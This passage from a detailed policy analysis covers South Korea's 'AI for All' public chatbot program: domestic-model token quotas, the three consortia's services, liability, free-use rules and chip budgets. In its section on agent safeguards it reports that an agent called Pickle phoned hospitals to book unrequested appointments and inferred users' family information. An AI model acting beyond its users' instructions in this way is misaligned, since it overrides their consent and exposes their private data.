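Here f is the fraction of questions that go to foreign models, F is the average length of a foreign answer and K is the average length of a Korean one. Solving for f gives the largest fraction that a service can send abroad under a given cap:

| Average Korean answer | Average foreign answer | Cap on foreign output | Most questions a service can send abroad |
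|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20% | 3.6% |
| 300 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 50% | 13% |
| 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20% | 5.9% |
| 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 50% | 20% |

The 500-token rows use the average answer length that Nam assumed when estimating how many people the government's chips could serve. The foreign figure is only an illustration. If foreign and Korean answers were equally long, the share of tokens would equal the share of questions, and a 20% cap would allow 20% of questions to go to foreign models.

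The dispute over whether the minimum is 50% or 80% matters a great deal in practice. With 300-token Korean answers, a service could send about one question in eight to a foreign model under a 50% minimum, but only about one in 28 under an 80% minimum.

### Hidden reasoning and other gaps in the count

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user often sees only the final result. The company running the service usually still pays for the hidden reasoning tokens. Lee didn't say whether these tokens would count.

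In the example above, suppose 1,700 of the foreign model's 2,000 tokens are hidden reasoning and users see only the other 300. The foreign share is 43% if all tokens count and 10% if only visible tokens count. The service would therefore fail an 80% domestic minimum under the first method and pass under the second.

Korean models can also reason at length. If their output averaged 1,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning, the foreign share in the full count would fall to 18%. A company could therefore meet the rule by having its Korean models reason for longer, whether or not the answers improved. The cost of running chips limits this but doesn't rule it out. Longer visible answers would have a similar effect. Doubling the Korean average from 300 to 600 tokens would cut the foreign share from 43% to 27%, but users would have twice as much to read.

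Counting output tokens also misses some work. A foreign model could read a long document and pass a 100-token summary to a Korean model, which then writes a 600-token answer. The foreign model would account for only 14% of the output tokens, though it may have done the hardest part. Some image generators don't produce images as tokens. The tender allows foreign models for multimodal work, so officials would need another way to count it.

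Models also divide text into tokens differently. The same Korean paragraph may come to more tokens in a foreign model than in one designed for Korean, which would make the foreign share look larger. An auditor could correct for this by recounting all visible text with a single method, but would then have to handle the text of users' conversations as well as the token totals.

Whether a winner meets the minimum also depends on which services and what period officials count together. Suppose a winner's general chatbot and public-service agent produce 90% of its output and run 90% on Korean models, while its specialized agent produces the rest and runs only 40% on Korean models. The whole service is 85% Korean and passes an 80% minimum, but the specialized agent would fail if officials checked it separately. Similarly, a company that fell below the minimum in its first month might still meet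 it over a year.

### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

The questions and answers that 안 published from the briefing don't cover who would audit the shares or what a company would lose by missing them. NIPA is the obvious auditor because it manages the agreements. But the raw data is in the companies' logs, and users can't tell from an answer which model produced it. NIPA would need access to those logs, or at least to independently checked totals.

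The ministry could check model shares in the yearly evaluation that Lee suggested for replacing little-used services. By then, a company might have served too much output from foreign models for most of a year. Dropping a popular service over its domestic share would take a free chatbot away from the people the program is meant to help. Cutting the company's chip allocation would be easier, but might make the service slower or worse.

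Some of the incentives also work against the rule. Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at MSIT, said in September that chip funding for 2027 would probably depend on how much people used each service, as 안 reported. A consortium that could attract more users with better answers from foreign models would have a financial reason to use those models as much as the rule allows. That makes an outside check more important. The simplest would be for each winner to publish how much output each model produced every month, which would reveal little about any user.

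### The argument over the quota

The economic case for the quota is that Korean developers need customers as well as subsidies. MSIT expects to spend about 120 billion won, or 40 billion won per team, on six months of chips for the three teams still in the foundation model contest. That money helps them train better models, but the quota gets the models used, and the 30% condition stops a large winner from keeping all that use for its own model. According to Edaily, Bae, the science minister, said the government would use the contest's results to build services that can compete with foreign AI.

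The other main argument, and the official one, is that using domestic models would reduce dependence on foreign companies. Haggard writes that if the government's wider AI plans succeed, South Korea would join the few countries "in control of their AI destiny".

This argument is stronger against some foreign models than others. A company that sends questions to a foreign provider's computers depends on that provider every day, but an organization can install an open-weight model on its own machines. The civil servants' platform includes one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS. OpenAI could stop releasing new versions, but it couldn't easily switch off copies that others already run. If dependence were the only concern, the tender could have treated open-weight models more leniently. The tender's conditions, as 안 and 박 report them, don't distinguish these from other foreign models, which fits the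 aim of building a Korean industry better than the aim of avoiding a cutoff.

The main objection is that users may get worse answers. Kim Se-woong, a vice president at Kakao, one of the winners, partly accepted this in September, when he said it might be hard for now to beat the tools of large American companies on performance alone. Kakao plans to compete on convenience instead. An industry source similarly told 서 that Korean models were preferable for the civil servants' platform but that replacing the foreign ones immediately would be difficult.

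The August results from the foundation model contest are the most recent official scores for several of these models. The table gives the average for the four teams:

| Part of the evaluation | Average score | Maximum | Average as a share of the maximum | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 22.5 | 40 | 56% | 4 points |
| Experts | 28.8 | 35 | 82% | 2.4 points |
| Users | 17.6 | 25 | 70% | 5 points |

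The benchmarks were the weakest part, and no team scored above 30 out of 40. Up to 25 of those points came from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models from around the world. Money Today reported that Motif scored highest of the four teams on that index, with 11.9 points. Some critics suspected "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to do well on known tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting.

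These scores are a poor measure of the gap with foreign models, because the ministry's results didn't include any. A low score can mean that a test is hard for every model. When MSIT looked for an extra team in January, it asked applicants to aim for at least 95% of the performance of the latest models worldwide, but the August averages don't show whether any team met that target. 유 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* that the ministry was reconsidering the contest's format because choosing a winner among Korean companies might not make the country competitive globally.

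The scores also show that benchmarks alone shouldn't decide the argument. Motif led on the international index but finished last overall because people found its model less useful than the others. For questions about the weather or a pension form, a Korean model that writes natural Korean and has good local information could be just as helpful as a foreign model that is better at advanced mathematics.

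The quality objection is therefore strongest for difficult questions, where the size of the quota matters a great deal. Suppose 5% of questions need a foreign model and answer lengths are the same as before. Sending them all to foreign models would make 26% of the output foreign. A service could do that under a 50% minimum, but under an 80% minimum it would have to give roughly a quarter of those questions to Korean models, even though the tender's exception allows foreign models to handle them.

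A 50% quota thus seems unlikely to hurt users much. An 80% quota measured in output tokens could make the service worse where Korean models are weakest, and users who noticed could easily take their hard questions back to ChatGPT. Korean developers would then lose the usage from which they could learn most about their models' weaknesses. The ministry could reduce this risk by counting questions instead of tokens, or by leaving approved exceptions out of the total. Either change would make it easier to use foreign models, so the ministry would need to check more strictly which questions require them.

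## What winners had to build: a chatbot and a public-service agent

Every winner has to offer a general chatbot and a public-service agent, and each bidder also had to propose a specialized agent. After the July briefing, 안 described the chatbot as one that answers everyday questions, searches for information and drafts documents, much like ChatGPT or Gemini.

The July rules set a December launch for both the chatbot and the public-service agent, but 안 gives no date for the specialized agent. NIPA now counts benefit alerts among the "specialized" services it plans for 2027, although the July rules included them in the public-service agent.

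Officials were not entirely consistent about how much the agent should do. 안 wrote that it would aim to handle applications for the user, but Koh promised only an agent "to assist with" finding and applying for services. Lee Jong-geun of MSIT, defending the chip supply at the briefing, described the job as linking some public functions to a chatbot. A bidder could reasonably have concluded that a modest agent would be enough for the first release.

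### Why the government tied them together

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told a cabinet meeting on 1 December that another free chatbot like the existing ones would have little appeal, so AI for All would match paid services and add agents connected to public and private services. 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*, reports Bae's claim that the service had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign AI. Neither 송's report nor AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) describes the test behind that figure or names the foreign products. Even if the figure is right, people who already pay for a foreign chatbot would need another reason to switch, which the agent is supposed to provide.

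Kim and Han had described the same strategy in July, with an agent that would handle everything from issuing certificates to applying for welfare. In a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 commissioned by the Financial News, 68.5% wanted to use AI for All for searches and questions. Help finding and applying for public services was the second most common answer, at 38.6%, 이구순 reported in November. The survey left out everyone over 59, including many of the people the government most wants to reach.

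Foreign companies can also build agents, but they lack a connection to Korean government systems, and the government decides who gets one. The agent's advantage over ChatGPT therefore depends more on whether ministries open their systems to the three consortiums than on Korean AI.

The interior ministry is also building something similar. It tested an AI version of Government24, the state's online portal for certificates and applications, for about three months from 9 March. The ministry counted a cumulative 28.48 million users, probably including repeat visits, and in June it announced a voice agent that would issue certificates from around the end of the year, according to 최호. 박동현 (2026) reported in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 'AI국민비서' 도입* that the ministry plans to combine Government24, its National Secretary notification service and its benefit alerts in a single personal assistant from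 2027. Koreans could then have a state assistant and three state-backed private ones that all do much the same paperwork. This would be useful if the assistants shared the same connections to government records, but it would be wasteful for each ministry to negotiate its own.

### One user, step by step

Yoon Mi-ja, an invented user, lives alone in Daegu and turns 65 next month. She may then qualify for the basic pension, a monthly payment for older people on lower incomes, but she has never looked into it. The full public-service agent would have to take her through these steps:

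| Step | What the agent needs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Proof of Yoon's identity and her permission to read particular records | The PASS identity service exists; SK Telecom is developing a link to it |
| Notice | Her age, the benefits she already gets and the pension rules | The rules are public; NIPA plans benefit alerts for 2027 |
| Eligibility check | Her income, property and household records | MSIT is negotiating access to public data with other ministries |
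| Application | A completed form, any supporting certificates and a way to submit them | SK Telecom is developing a certificate function; Kakao aims to handle applications in its chat |

The agent can't alert Yoon to a benefit she has never heard of unless it may already look at some of her records, so she would have to give permission when she signs up, before she knows what it will be used for. At that point, a company can most easily ask for broad permission, which is the hardest kind to supervise. Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the Personal Information Protection Commission, said in September that one-time consent wasn't enough for agents, 이구순 reported. She said organizations should keep checking that an agent uses its authority properly, and should be able to prove it.

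The eligibility check is the hardest step. An AI industry source told 이구순 that the government had no common standard for how much access a privately built service could have to public data and administrative systems. Public bodies say they can't give private companies blanket access to official records or personal information. The law also sets different conditions depending on the type of data and its purpose, so permission to see Yoon's address wouldn't cover her income.

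A chatbot can partly get around this by asking Yoon for her income and savings and comparing her answers with the published limits. Ordinary chatbots can already do this without a connection to the government. But the result depends on the accuracy of her figures, and she has to know enough to ask.

At the application step, PASS can confirm Yoon's identity, but not that she has read the form and wants to send it, so a careful agent would show her the finished application and wait for a clear yes. The pension office would also have to accept applications from an agent. Fetching a certificate from Government24 doesn't solve that, because a certificate is only one of the papers that might go with a claim.

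### Three products under one brand

MSIT announced on 2 December that the three services would keep AI for All as their shared brand, despite the autumn contest for a new name. All three companies preferred it to the other candidates. Each service will show both the shared brand and its own name on screen (김동원, 2026, *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*).

The table combines the companies' plans from 김동원's article, the August announcements in 안 and 정, and *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026). Many of the planned functions won't be ready at launch.

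| | A.dot All (에이닷올) | TokTok Baksa (톡톡박사) | Ieum Cube (이음큐브) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead company | SK Telecom | Kakao | KT |
| Ways to use it | App, web, phone calls and text messages | KakaoTalk, with phone access through LG Uplus | App, web, the Daum portal and Genie TV |
| Public services | 83 kinds of certificate through Government24 and PASS | Applications for documents and services inside the chat | Alerts about benefits a user can apply for |
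| Specialized functions | Advice based on health records, hospital bookings, calls to shops and public offices | Agents for jobs, finance and health, and a marketplace for other companies' agents | Product comparison, fashion and property, with farming and startup advice later |

SK Telecom's public-service plan is the most concrete because it names the certificates, the portal and the identity check. Its phone service also fits the program's aim of reaching people who don't use AI, because someone like Yoon could call or text a number without installing anything. SK Telecom's August announcement didn't name its outside models. The company told a meeting on 4 September that it would combine A.X K2 with models from Upstage, LG AI Research and Motif, according to *'모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은* (김미정, 2026).

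KT's plan comes closest to the July description of an agent that approaches people first, because KT says it will alert users to benefits they can claim. It is also the most vulnerable to delays in opening government data. KT can build its other functions without waiting for ministries because they depend mainly on partners such as the property site Zigbang and the fashion shop Musinsa.

Kakao wants users to be able to search, apply, book and pay in one conversation. TokTok Baksa's users will talk to a character named Boksimi. Kakao is also opening the service to outside developers through PlayMCP, its platform for connecting other companies' tools to AI. This could soon give it more agents than either rival, but Kakao would then have to check the safety of agents it didn't build.

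Bae told the companies at the September meeting that people would be very disappointed if the first version looked much like the services the operators and platforms already had. By that standard, a renamed existing chatbot would be a poor start even if it met every rule.

### Whether a service inside KakaoTalk stands on its own

Each winner must launch a separate service rather than add a few functions to an existing app. Lee Jong-geun said companies could propose an app, a website or something else.

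SK Telecom and KT pass this test fairly easily, since both planned their own apps as well as links to other products. Kakao's case is less clear. According to *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동* (박종진, 2026), it chose to work mainly inside KakaoTalk, which has 49 million users, so that people wouldn't have to install anything.

Lee's answer is compatible with this design because it requires a separate *service* but leaves the form up to the company. TokTok Baksa has its own name and combines a general chatbot with agents, which is more than a few extra functions. MSIT heard Kakao describe the plan at the September meeting and still announced TokTok Baksa in December as one of the three services, which is good evidence that the ministry accepts the design. It doesn't show how the ministry would treat a more limited version.

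The purpose of the rule suggests a stricter test. If the program only improved KakaoTalk, the state would be paying to strengthen a product that already dominates Korean messaging, and it would be hard to tell what the public had received in return. A separate service should therefore have:

- a clear way in, so that users know when they are using AI for All and when they are using an ordinary KakaoTalk feature;
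- its own terms and data settings, so that consent to one doesn't quietly cover the other;
- its own user count, which leaves out people who open KakaoTalk only to send a message.

The user count matters most because usage may affect how many chips Kakao gets later. Kakao aims for 5 million monthly active users by the end of 2026, about a tenth of KakaoTalk's user base. If Kakao placed TokTok Baksa at the top of every chat list, many people could open it once by accident and count as active users for that month. MSIT could prevent this by counting only people who ask a question or complete a task.

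Kakao's plan probably meets these tests, but the final product could still fail them. The shared brand helps with the entry point, while the data settings and counting method are harder for an outsider to judge before launch.

Working inside KakaoTalk also helps the public, because many older people already know how to send a message there and a new app would put some of them off. People who avoid KakaoTalk can't easily use TokTok Baksa, but LG Uplus and Kakao planned a light version of a phone service for this year, and people can also choose from two other products.

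### Who holds the data and who answers for mistakes

The companies hold the data and are responsible for storing it, and for leaks and errors. Lee said in July that they could use it to improve their services if users agreed, or if they first removed or masked personal details. The government promised to look closely at how they use and manage it because this is a state program, but Lee didn't describe any inspections or penalties.

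Masking personal details works less well for conversations than for simple records. If Yoon describes her illness, her neighborhood and her late husband's job, removing her name may not hide who she is.

Data has become a more political issue since July. At the December cabinet meeting, President Lee Jae-myung said Korea was building public AI partly to prevent leaks of national data. "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," Lee said, according to AsiaOne. In practice, three private companies will manage the data. Lee also proposed a "data dividend", a reward for people who share records of how they use AI. This would give users something in return, but it would also encourage people who need money to reveal more about themselves.

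On 23 October, opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-gyeom asked in parliament who would compensate an older person if the AI gave them wrong advice about claiming the basic pension. Each service involves many companies and several models, so it could be hard to determine who was at fault. Kim also cited a National Assembly Research Service review, which found that it would be difficult for the state to compensate users directly. Kim said people might still expect the state to pay because the name AI for All suggests a government service. Bae replied that every service had an operator, however many models it used, and promised to clarify how responsibility was divided among the companies, as 서효빈 and 안세준 reported.

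MSIT followed up with a written answer to Kim's office, which 서효빈 reported on 6 November. MSIT planned to discuss terms of use that would require companies to accept and investigate users' complaints and deal with compensation. It was also considering letting users see or obtain the usage records they need to prove harm.

Those records could decide a case. Suppose TokTok Baksa wrongly tells Yoon that she doesn't qualify, so she applies a year late and loses a year of payments. Without a record of the conversation, she can't show what the chatbot told her, and if she used the phone service, she may not have any text to save. Kakao would have the recording and the logs, and would also investigate her complaint.

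Terms of use are a weak way to secure these protections because a company writes its own terms and can usually change them. The three companies could also end up with different procedures. Kim wants a legal right to the records and has offered to look at changing the law. MSIT could provide some of this protection sooner by requiring identical minimum terms in its agreements with the winners.

The terms also can't settle a dispute with a public body. If an agent sends the pension office the wrong form or reads an outdated income record, Yoon's contract with Kakao doesn't oblige the office to reopen her case. Experts told 이구순 that the government needed to decide how AI companies and public agencies share responsibility for such mistakes, and where users could appeal. This becomes urgent once agents start submitting applications, whereas people can at least check a chatbot's advice before acting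 on it.

### Safeguards for agents

NIPA's president, Park Yun-gyu, told reporters on 26 November that officials hadn't given much weight to agent risks when they first planned AI for All. He now expected the companies to offer stronger protection for personal data and against side effects, according to *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화"* (이나연, 2026).

Users of an agent named Pickle had recently reported that it phoned hospitals to make appointments they hadn't requested and inferred personal information about their families from connected data. The AI for All agents could fail in similar ways, since SK Telecom wants its agent to use medical histories, book hospital visits and make phone calls.

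South Korea's three mobile operators and Naver have restricted AI agents from calling their customer service lines on a user's behalf, partly because of identity checks. SK Telecom, one of the three operators, is building an agent that calls other organizations while limiting such calls to its own staff. A public office could have the same doubts about a call from A.dot All. If many organizations refuse these calls, the agent will mostly be useful within its own consortium, which is the "half-service" that experts warned of in 이구순's report.

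Moon Jang-won, who heads NIPA's AI utilization division, said the three companies were sharing their work on privacy, security and guardrails (limits on what an AI system may do) and discussing how to manage the risks. NIPA also wants to settle privacy and security arrangements before it opens the platform to other agent developers. These steps are sensible, but 이나연's report describes only discussions and expectations and lists no specific safeguard that a company must have in place by launch.

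More detailed proposals came from outside the program:

| Proposal | What it would do for Yoon | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A user-protection guide from the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body | Tell her what the agent may do, when it needs her approval, what it has done, how to stop it and how to seek redress | Draft; unlikely to appear this year |
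| An AI user-protection law for the broadcasting and communications regulator | Require her approval before important actions, a record of every action and an immediate stop function | Outline from a research group |
| Changes to the AI Basic Act | Define agents in law and set rules for them | Under review at MSIT |

The proposed user-protection law would also presume that the company was at fault if its agent caused harm by acting without the user's confirmation, according to an outline 서효빈 reported on 30 November. The company would have to show that it had acted properly, and Yoon would no longer have to prove what went wrong inside a system she can't see.

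A confirmation button has limits, though, because people often press "agree" without reading, especially after repeated requests. Park Tae-woong, who works on public-sector AI for the presidential AI strategy committee, argued at a conference on 12 November that companies shouldn't escape responsibility just because the user pressed a button. 안세준 reported that Park said the agent's provider and the payment company should be liable first when an agent makes a transaction outside the user's explicit instructions.

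Companies object that overlapping laws would raise costs without adding much protection. An internet industry representative also said service providers could be liable for technical features they can't change because another company built the model. That is a fair concern about how companies divide liability, but a less convincing reason to leave the user unpaid, since the operator can compensate Yoon and then recover the money from the model developer under their contract.

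None of these proposals will be law by 15 December, and a prosecutor at the November debate expected the ministries to need years to agree. The existing AI Basic Act requires companies to tell people they are using AI, and requires risk management and human supervision for high-impact uses. For other protections, the first users will depend on the companies' own safeguards and on whatever NIPA has written into its agreements.

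### What will work on 15 December

Officials describe the first release in slightly different ways. Bae told the cabinet that the chatbot would help with government services, including taxes and issuing certificates. NIPA said in November that the December release would focus on general AI such as the chatbot, and that agents for specific tasks would follow in 2027 if it secured more money. The two accounts are consistent if the chatbot launches with a few public functions and the full agent comes later.

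| Function | Evidence | Likely at launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, search and drafting | NIPA names the general chatbot as the focus of the release | Yes, in all three products |
| Explaining taxes and public services | Bae included tax help in the service | Yes |
| Suggestions based on location | Bae said the service would detect where users are | Yes, though perhaps not in every product |
| Issuing certificates | Bae promised help with them; SK Telecom was still developing its function in late November | Probably in A.dot All, less certain in the others |
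| Applying for welfare benefits | Kakao has it as a goal, without a firm date | Doubtful |
| Alerts about unclaimed benefits | NIPA plans them for 2027 | No |
| Booking KTX high-speed trains | NIPA plans it for 2027 | No |

"Help" with certificates could mean explaining which certificate Yoon needs and sending her to Government24, or it could mean confirming her identity and delivering the document in the chat. Only a chatbot that does the second is an agent. SK Telecom has planned that version since August, so it is the most likely of the three to have it ready, but the figure of 83 certificates is a target until someone outside the company has used the function.

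Tax help may also be limited at first. One of the government's ten AI projects for everyday life, built with the National Tax Service, is a phone and chatbot service that gives taxpayers personal advice, according to Shin & Kim's *국민 체감 AI 서비스 확산을 위한 「AI 민생 10대 프로젝트」 본격 착수* (2026). NIPA plans to connect these projects to AI for All. Until it does, the AI for All chatbots can explain a deduction from published rules but probably can't check whether a particular user has already claimed it.

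The December version will most likely answer Yoon's questions about the basic pension if she thinks to ask. She may also be able to get a certificate through A.dot All. It won't tell her that she is about to qualify, and she will probably have to make the claim herself.

This falls short of the July rules, which required a public-service agent in December that could alert people, check their eligibility and apply on their behalf. The winners aren't solely to blame, because they can't check records that ministries haven't opened, and MSIT was still negotiating that access less than three weeks before launch. MSIT set a deadline that depended on decisions by other parts of the government, apparently without securing those decisions before it opened the tender.

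Delaying the riskier functions is still the better choice. An agent that submitted pension claims without agreed rules on access, liability or appeals could do more harm than a chatbot that only explained how to file them. Bae told the cabinet that the finished version might not arrive until the end of 2027. Until then, the main feature meant to set AI for All apart from foreign chatbots will be largely missing.

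## What had to be free and unlimited, and who pays

The tender's rule is narrower than the AI for All slogan, "free and unlimited". 안 reported from the July briefing that the essential functions of the general chatbot and the public-service agent must "in principle" be free and have no usage limit. Companies may run advertising in specialized services and advanced functions, charge for them, or earn money from them in some other way.

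MSIT kept this arrangement when it announced the winners in August. According to 김동원, the ministry let companies look for revenue as long as this didn't harm the service's public character, because agents use more tokens as they become more capable. Officials could use that condition to object to a charge even on an advanced function, but it is too vague for a company to know in advance which charges they would reject.

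안 does not list the essential functions, but everything in the ministry's description of the two products, from drafting documents to applying for benefits, should be free. Users can be charged for the specialized agents. Advanced functions are harder to identify, because almost any feature can have an advanced version.

### Where the free part ends

These are likely answers for some things a company might want to do:

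| What the company does | Within the rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses more than 50 questions a day | No | This is a usage limit on an essential function |
| Charges for a health or property agent | Yes | These are specialized services |
| Puts advertising beside ordinary answers | Probably not | 안 mentions advertising only for specialized and advanced functions |
| Charges for long reasoning | Unclear | It could be an advanced function or just a good answer to a hard question |
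| Charges for making images | Unclear | Many chatbots include it, but the ministry's description doesn't |
| Slows everyone down at busy times | Probably yes | Nobody loses access |
| Slows down only heavy users, or moves them to a weaker model | Unclear | It works much like a usage limit |

Long reasoning matters most because it costs the most. A model that uses 2,000 tokens to answer a hard question generates nearly seven times as much text as one that uses 300. A company could fairly call that an advanced function, but a student who asks the free chatbot for help with a difficult proof is still asking an ordinary question, and the chatbot has to determine how long to reason without charging the student.

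The fee rule also interacts with the domestic-model rule, because the tasks that the tender leaves open to foreign models, difficult reasoning and images, also look most like advanced functions. A company could keep everything that runs on Korean models free and charge for the rest. This would help pay its foreign suppliers, but it would recreate a problem the program is meant to solve. As 김동원 described it, the government's complaint is that daily limits on free foreign chatbots widen the gap between people who pay for powerful AI and people who don't.

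Bae set a higher standard by promising the cabinet a free service close to paid chatbots, 김동원 reported. Paid subscriptions mainly offer better models, more reasoning and higher limits, so a free service without much reasoning would be hard to describe as close to a paid one. Bae's remark isn't a rule, but it would make charging for reasoning politically awkward.

Slowing the chatbot's answers is the easiest way to ration it quietly. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds. If demand is twice what the chips can serve at that speed, a company can cut the speed to about 25 tokens a second, so everyone waits 20 seconds but nobody hits a usage limit. At ten times the planned load, the wait would be well over a minute, and many people would give up. The July rules, as 안 reported them, include no minimum speed. MSIT could write one into the agreements.

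### What the winners have said about charging

None of the three winners seems to have announced a price, a paid tier or advertising. Their published plans focus on what the services will do and how people will reach them. But several of those functions could earn money without charging users.

Commissions could come from shopping, bookings, payments and Kakao's planned marketplace for other companies' agents. KT will also connect its service to the price-comparison site Danawa, 최 and 윤 reported.

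Commissions are hard to classify under the fee rule. Suppose someone asks KT's chatbot for a warm coat under 100,000 won and it suggests three from its fashion partner, Musinsa. This is an ordinary search, which should be free, and the user pays nothing extra. But if Musinsa pays KT for the sale, the answer is close to an advertisement. Many users would want to know that before trusting it, especially in a service that carries the government's name. The ministry could cite its condition about public character as grounds for requiring a label on such answers.

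Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI company 42Maru, told 김동원 that the first stage had to be free and that each operator would then have to find its own business model. Kim said search engines had the same problem in the early years of the internet, until search advertising solved it. His comparison gives some hope that the companies will eventually find a model, but it also suggests that they will look to advertising for revenue. 김동원 added that nobody in Korea or abroad had yet settled on a revenue model that suits AI services.

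### The chips for 2026

State support in 2026 consists of up to 512 B200 chips. 안 reported the planned split:

| Number of winners | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 256 | 256 | None |
| Three | 256 | 128 | 128 |

The final numbers could change depending on the evaluation results and how many chips each company requested. After the ministry chose three winners, 박 (2026) confirmed in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표* that the allocation would be unequal. A sentence in that article could mean that each consortium gets 512 chips, but 512 is the total in both the July plan and 김동원's report on the winners.

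The state added a third winner without supplying more chips by halving the second-placed company's allocation. Nam, writing in July before the number of winners was known, assumed 256 chips for each operator, so estimates based on that figure are double what they should be for two of the three services.

At the briefing, a questioner asked whether companies could use the chips for training or improvements at quiet times, such as overnight. Lee Jong-geun was open to some such use but left the limits to be decided later. Without limits, a winner could use the chips at night to improve a model it also sells to businesses. That would partly fit the program's aims, since the government wants better Korean models, but developers competing for the same customers wouldn't get the same help.

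### What the companies put in

The winners also have to contribute their own money. The Next Web wrote that they must match the government's chip support, which sounds like one won of company money for each won of public support. Nam described a more flexible arrangement where each operator estimates how many users and questions it will get and invests accordingly.

Nam's version fits the scoring better, since the bonus points for matching imply that the amount varied between bidders. Both versions could still be right if the tender set a minimum and rewarded anything above it.

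If a company's contribution is based on its own forecast, it can predict few users to justify a small investment, and then has an excuse when the service slows down. The contest reduced this problem somewhat, because a bidder that forecast few users would have scored badly on its strategy for winning them.

The contribution doesn't have to be all cash. 박 reported that some consortia would use chips they already owned to develop their services. This raises total capacity above 512 chips, by an amount the companies haven't disclosed. It also makes audits harder, because a company can move its own chips back to other work while the program's inspectors aren't checking, whereas a cash contribution leaves a record.

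### The 2027 budget

From 2027 the state also plans to help pay for running the services. The ministry's budget proposal, which the cabinet approved on 1 September, sets aside 250 billion won for AI for All. According to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, Gong Jin-ho of MSIT said the money included the rent for about 2,000 B200s. He said this would be enough for about 10 million users a day and called the budget sufficient.

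AI for All's 250 billion won is under 3% of the 9.42 trillion won proposed for the ministry's AI spending. The government wants to spend 15 times as much, 3.85 trillion won, on 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips for developing frontier models.

The government also lists the program as "participatory budgeting", a scheme from 2018 in which members of the public propose and rank spending. *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억* (손, 2026) reported that the scheme's total for 2027 had risen 22-fold to a record 301 billion won. AI for All makes up 83% of that. The other 20 projects total 51 billion won, still well above this year's 13.7 billion but a much smaller increase.

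A citizens' panel of about 600 people voted on its preferences before the budget office settled the list. But AI for All was already among the president's national tasks in September 2025, so the label is weak evidence that the idea came from the public. The same budget list includes about 20 billion won for shared AI subscriptions for university students, so the government is also trying the simpler approach of helping people pay for a subscription.

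The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It kept the ministry's AI budget at the 9.4 trillion won proposed in September, according to 김 (2026) in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. 김 gives no separate figure for AI for All. Its 250 billion won probably survived, since the total didn't change, but lawmakers could have moved money between programs. The program's line in the final budget would show whether they did.

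Taxpayers pay for all of this support. The Next Web attributes South Korea's ability to fund its AI plans to a tax windfall from the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. If so, a program that needs money every year depends on a highly cyclical industry.

### Checking the price of the chips

The government hasn't put a price on the 512 chips it is lending in 2026. One basis for an estimate is the Independent AI Foundation Model project, where MSIT expects six months of chips to cost about 40 billion won for each of the three teams.

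The article in which 안 reported that figure puts the number of chips at about 1,000. It doesn't specify the type of chip, and it is unclear about whether each team gets 1,000 or all three share them, which changes the price by a factor of three.

Gong's figures for 2027 help here because they are specifically about B200s. If 250 billion won covers a year's rent for 2,000 of them, one B200 can cost at most 125 million won a year, or 62.5 million for six months. The true price should be lower, since the money covers other things too. The table compares the two readings with that ceiling:

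| Basis | One chip for six months | 512 chips for six months | 2,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for each team | 40 million won | 20 billion won | 160 billion won |
| 1,000 chips shared by three teams | 120 million won | 61 billion won | 480 billion won |
| Ceiling from the 2027 budget | 62.5 million won | 32 billion won | 250 billion won |

If the three teams shared 1,000 chips, 2,000 chips at the same price per chip would cost almost twice the entire 2027 budget for AI for All. If each team had 1,000 chips, the cost would fit within that budget and leave about 90 billion won for other costs. So 20 billion won is a reasonable estimate for six months of 512 chips, and 32 billion is a rough upper limit. The comparison assumes that the 2027 lease lasts the whole year and that the two projects pay similar prices. If the model teams use a more expensive chip than the B200,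 the real figure for AI for All would be lower.

By the end of 2026, the winners will have had the chips for less than six months. If they received them in early September and keep them until the end of December, the rent would come to about 14 billion won. Matching won for won, the first-place company would owe about 7 billion won. The 2027 budget is about 18 times the value of the 2026 chips, so the state's main financial commitment begins after the launch.

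### How many people the chips can serve

The program's target of 10 million monthly users works out to about 19,500 people for each of its 512 chips. They don't all use the chatbot at once, so a chip can serve many of them in turn, and it can also work on many answers at the same time.

Nam's estimate starts from Nvidia's own test results, in which one B200 chip generates about 10,000 tokens a second with Meta's medium-sized Llama 3.3 model. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, the chip can serve 200 people at once. Nam assumes four questions per person per day, 500 tokens per answer and a peak six times as busy as the average. On those assumptions, 256 chips can serve 18.4 million people a day.

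The calculation behind this is:

daily users per chip = (R × 86,400) ÷ (P × Q × L)

R is the number of tokens the chip generates per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. P is the ratio of peak to average traffic, Q is the number of questions each user asks per day, and L is the number of tokens in each answer. Nam's figures give 72,000 daily users per chip.

The result depends heavily on the model and the questions. The next table keeps the peak at six times the average and varies the rest. The slower speed of 2,500 tokens a second illustrates what might happen with a larger model.

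| Situation | Tokens per second | Questions per day | Tokens per answer | Daily users per chip | Daily users on 512 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam's assumptions | 10,000 | 4 | 500 | 72,000 | 36.9 million |
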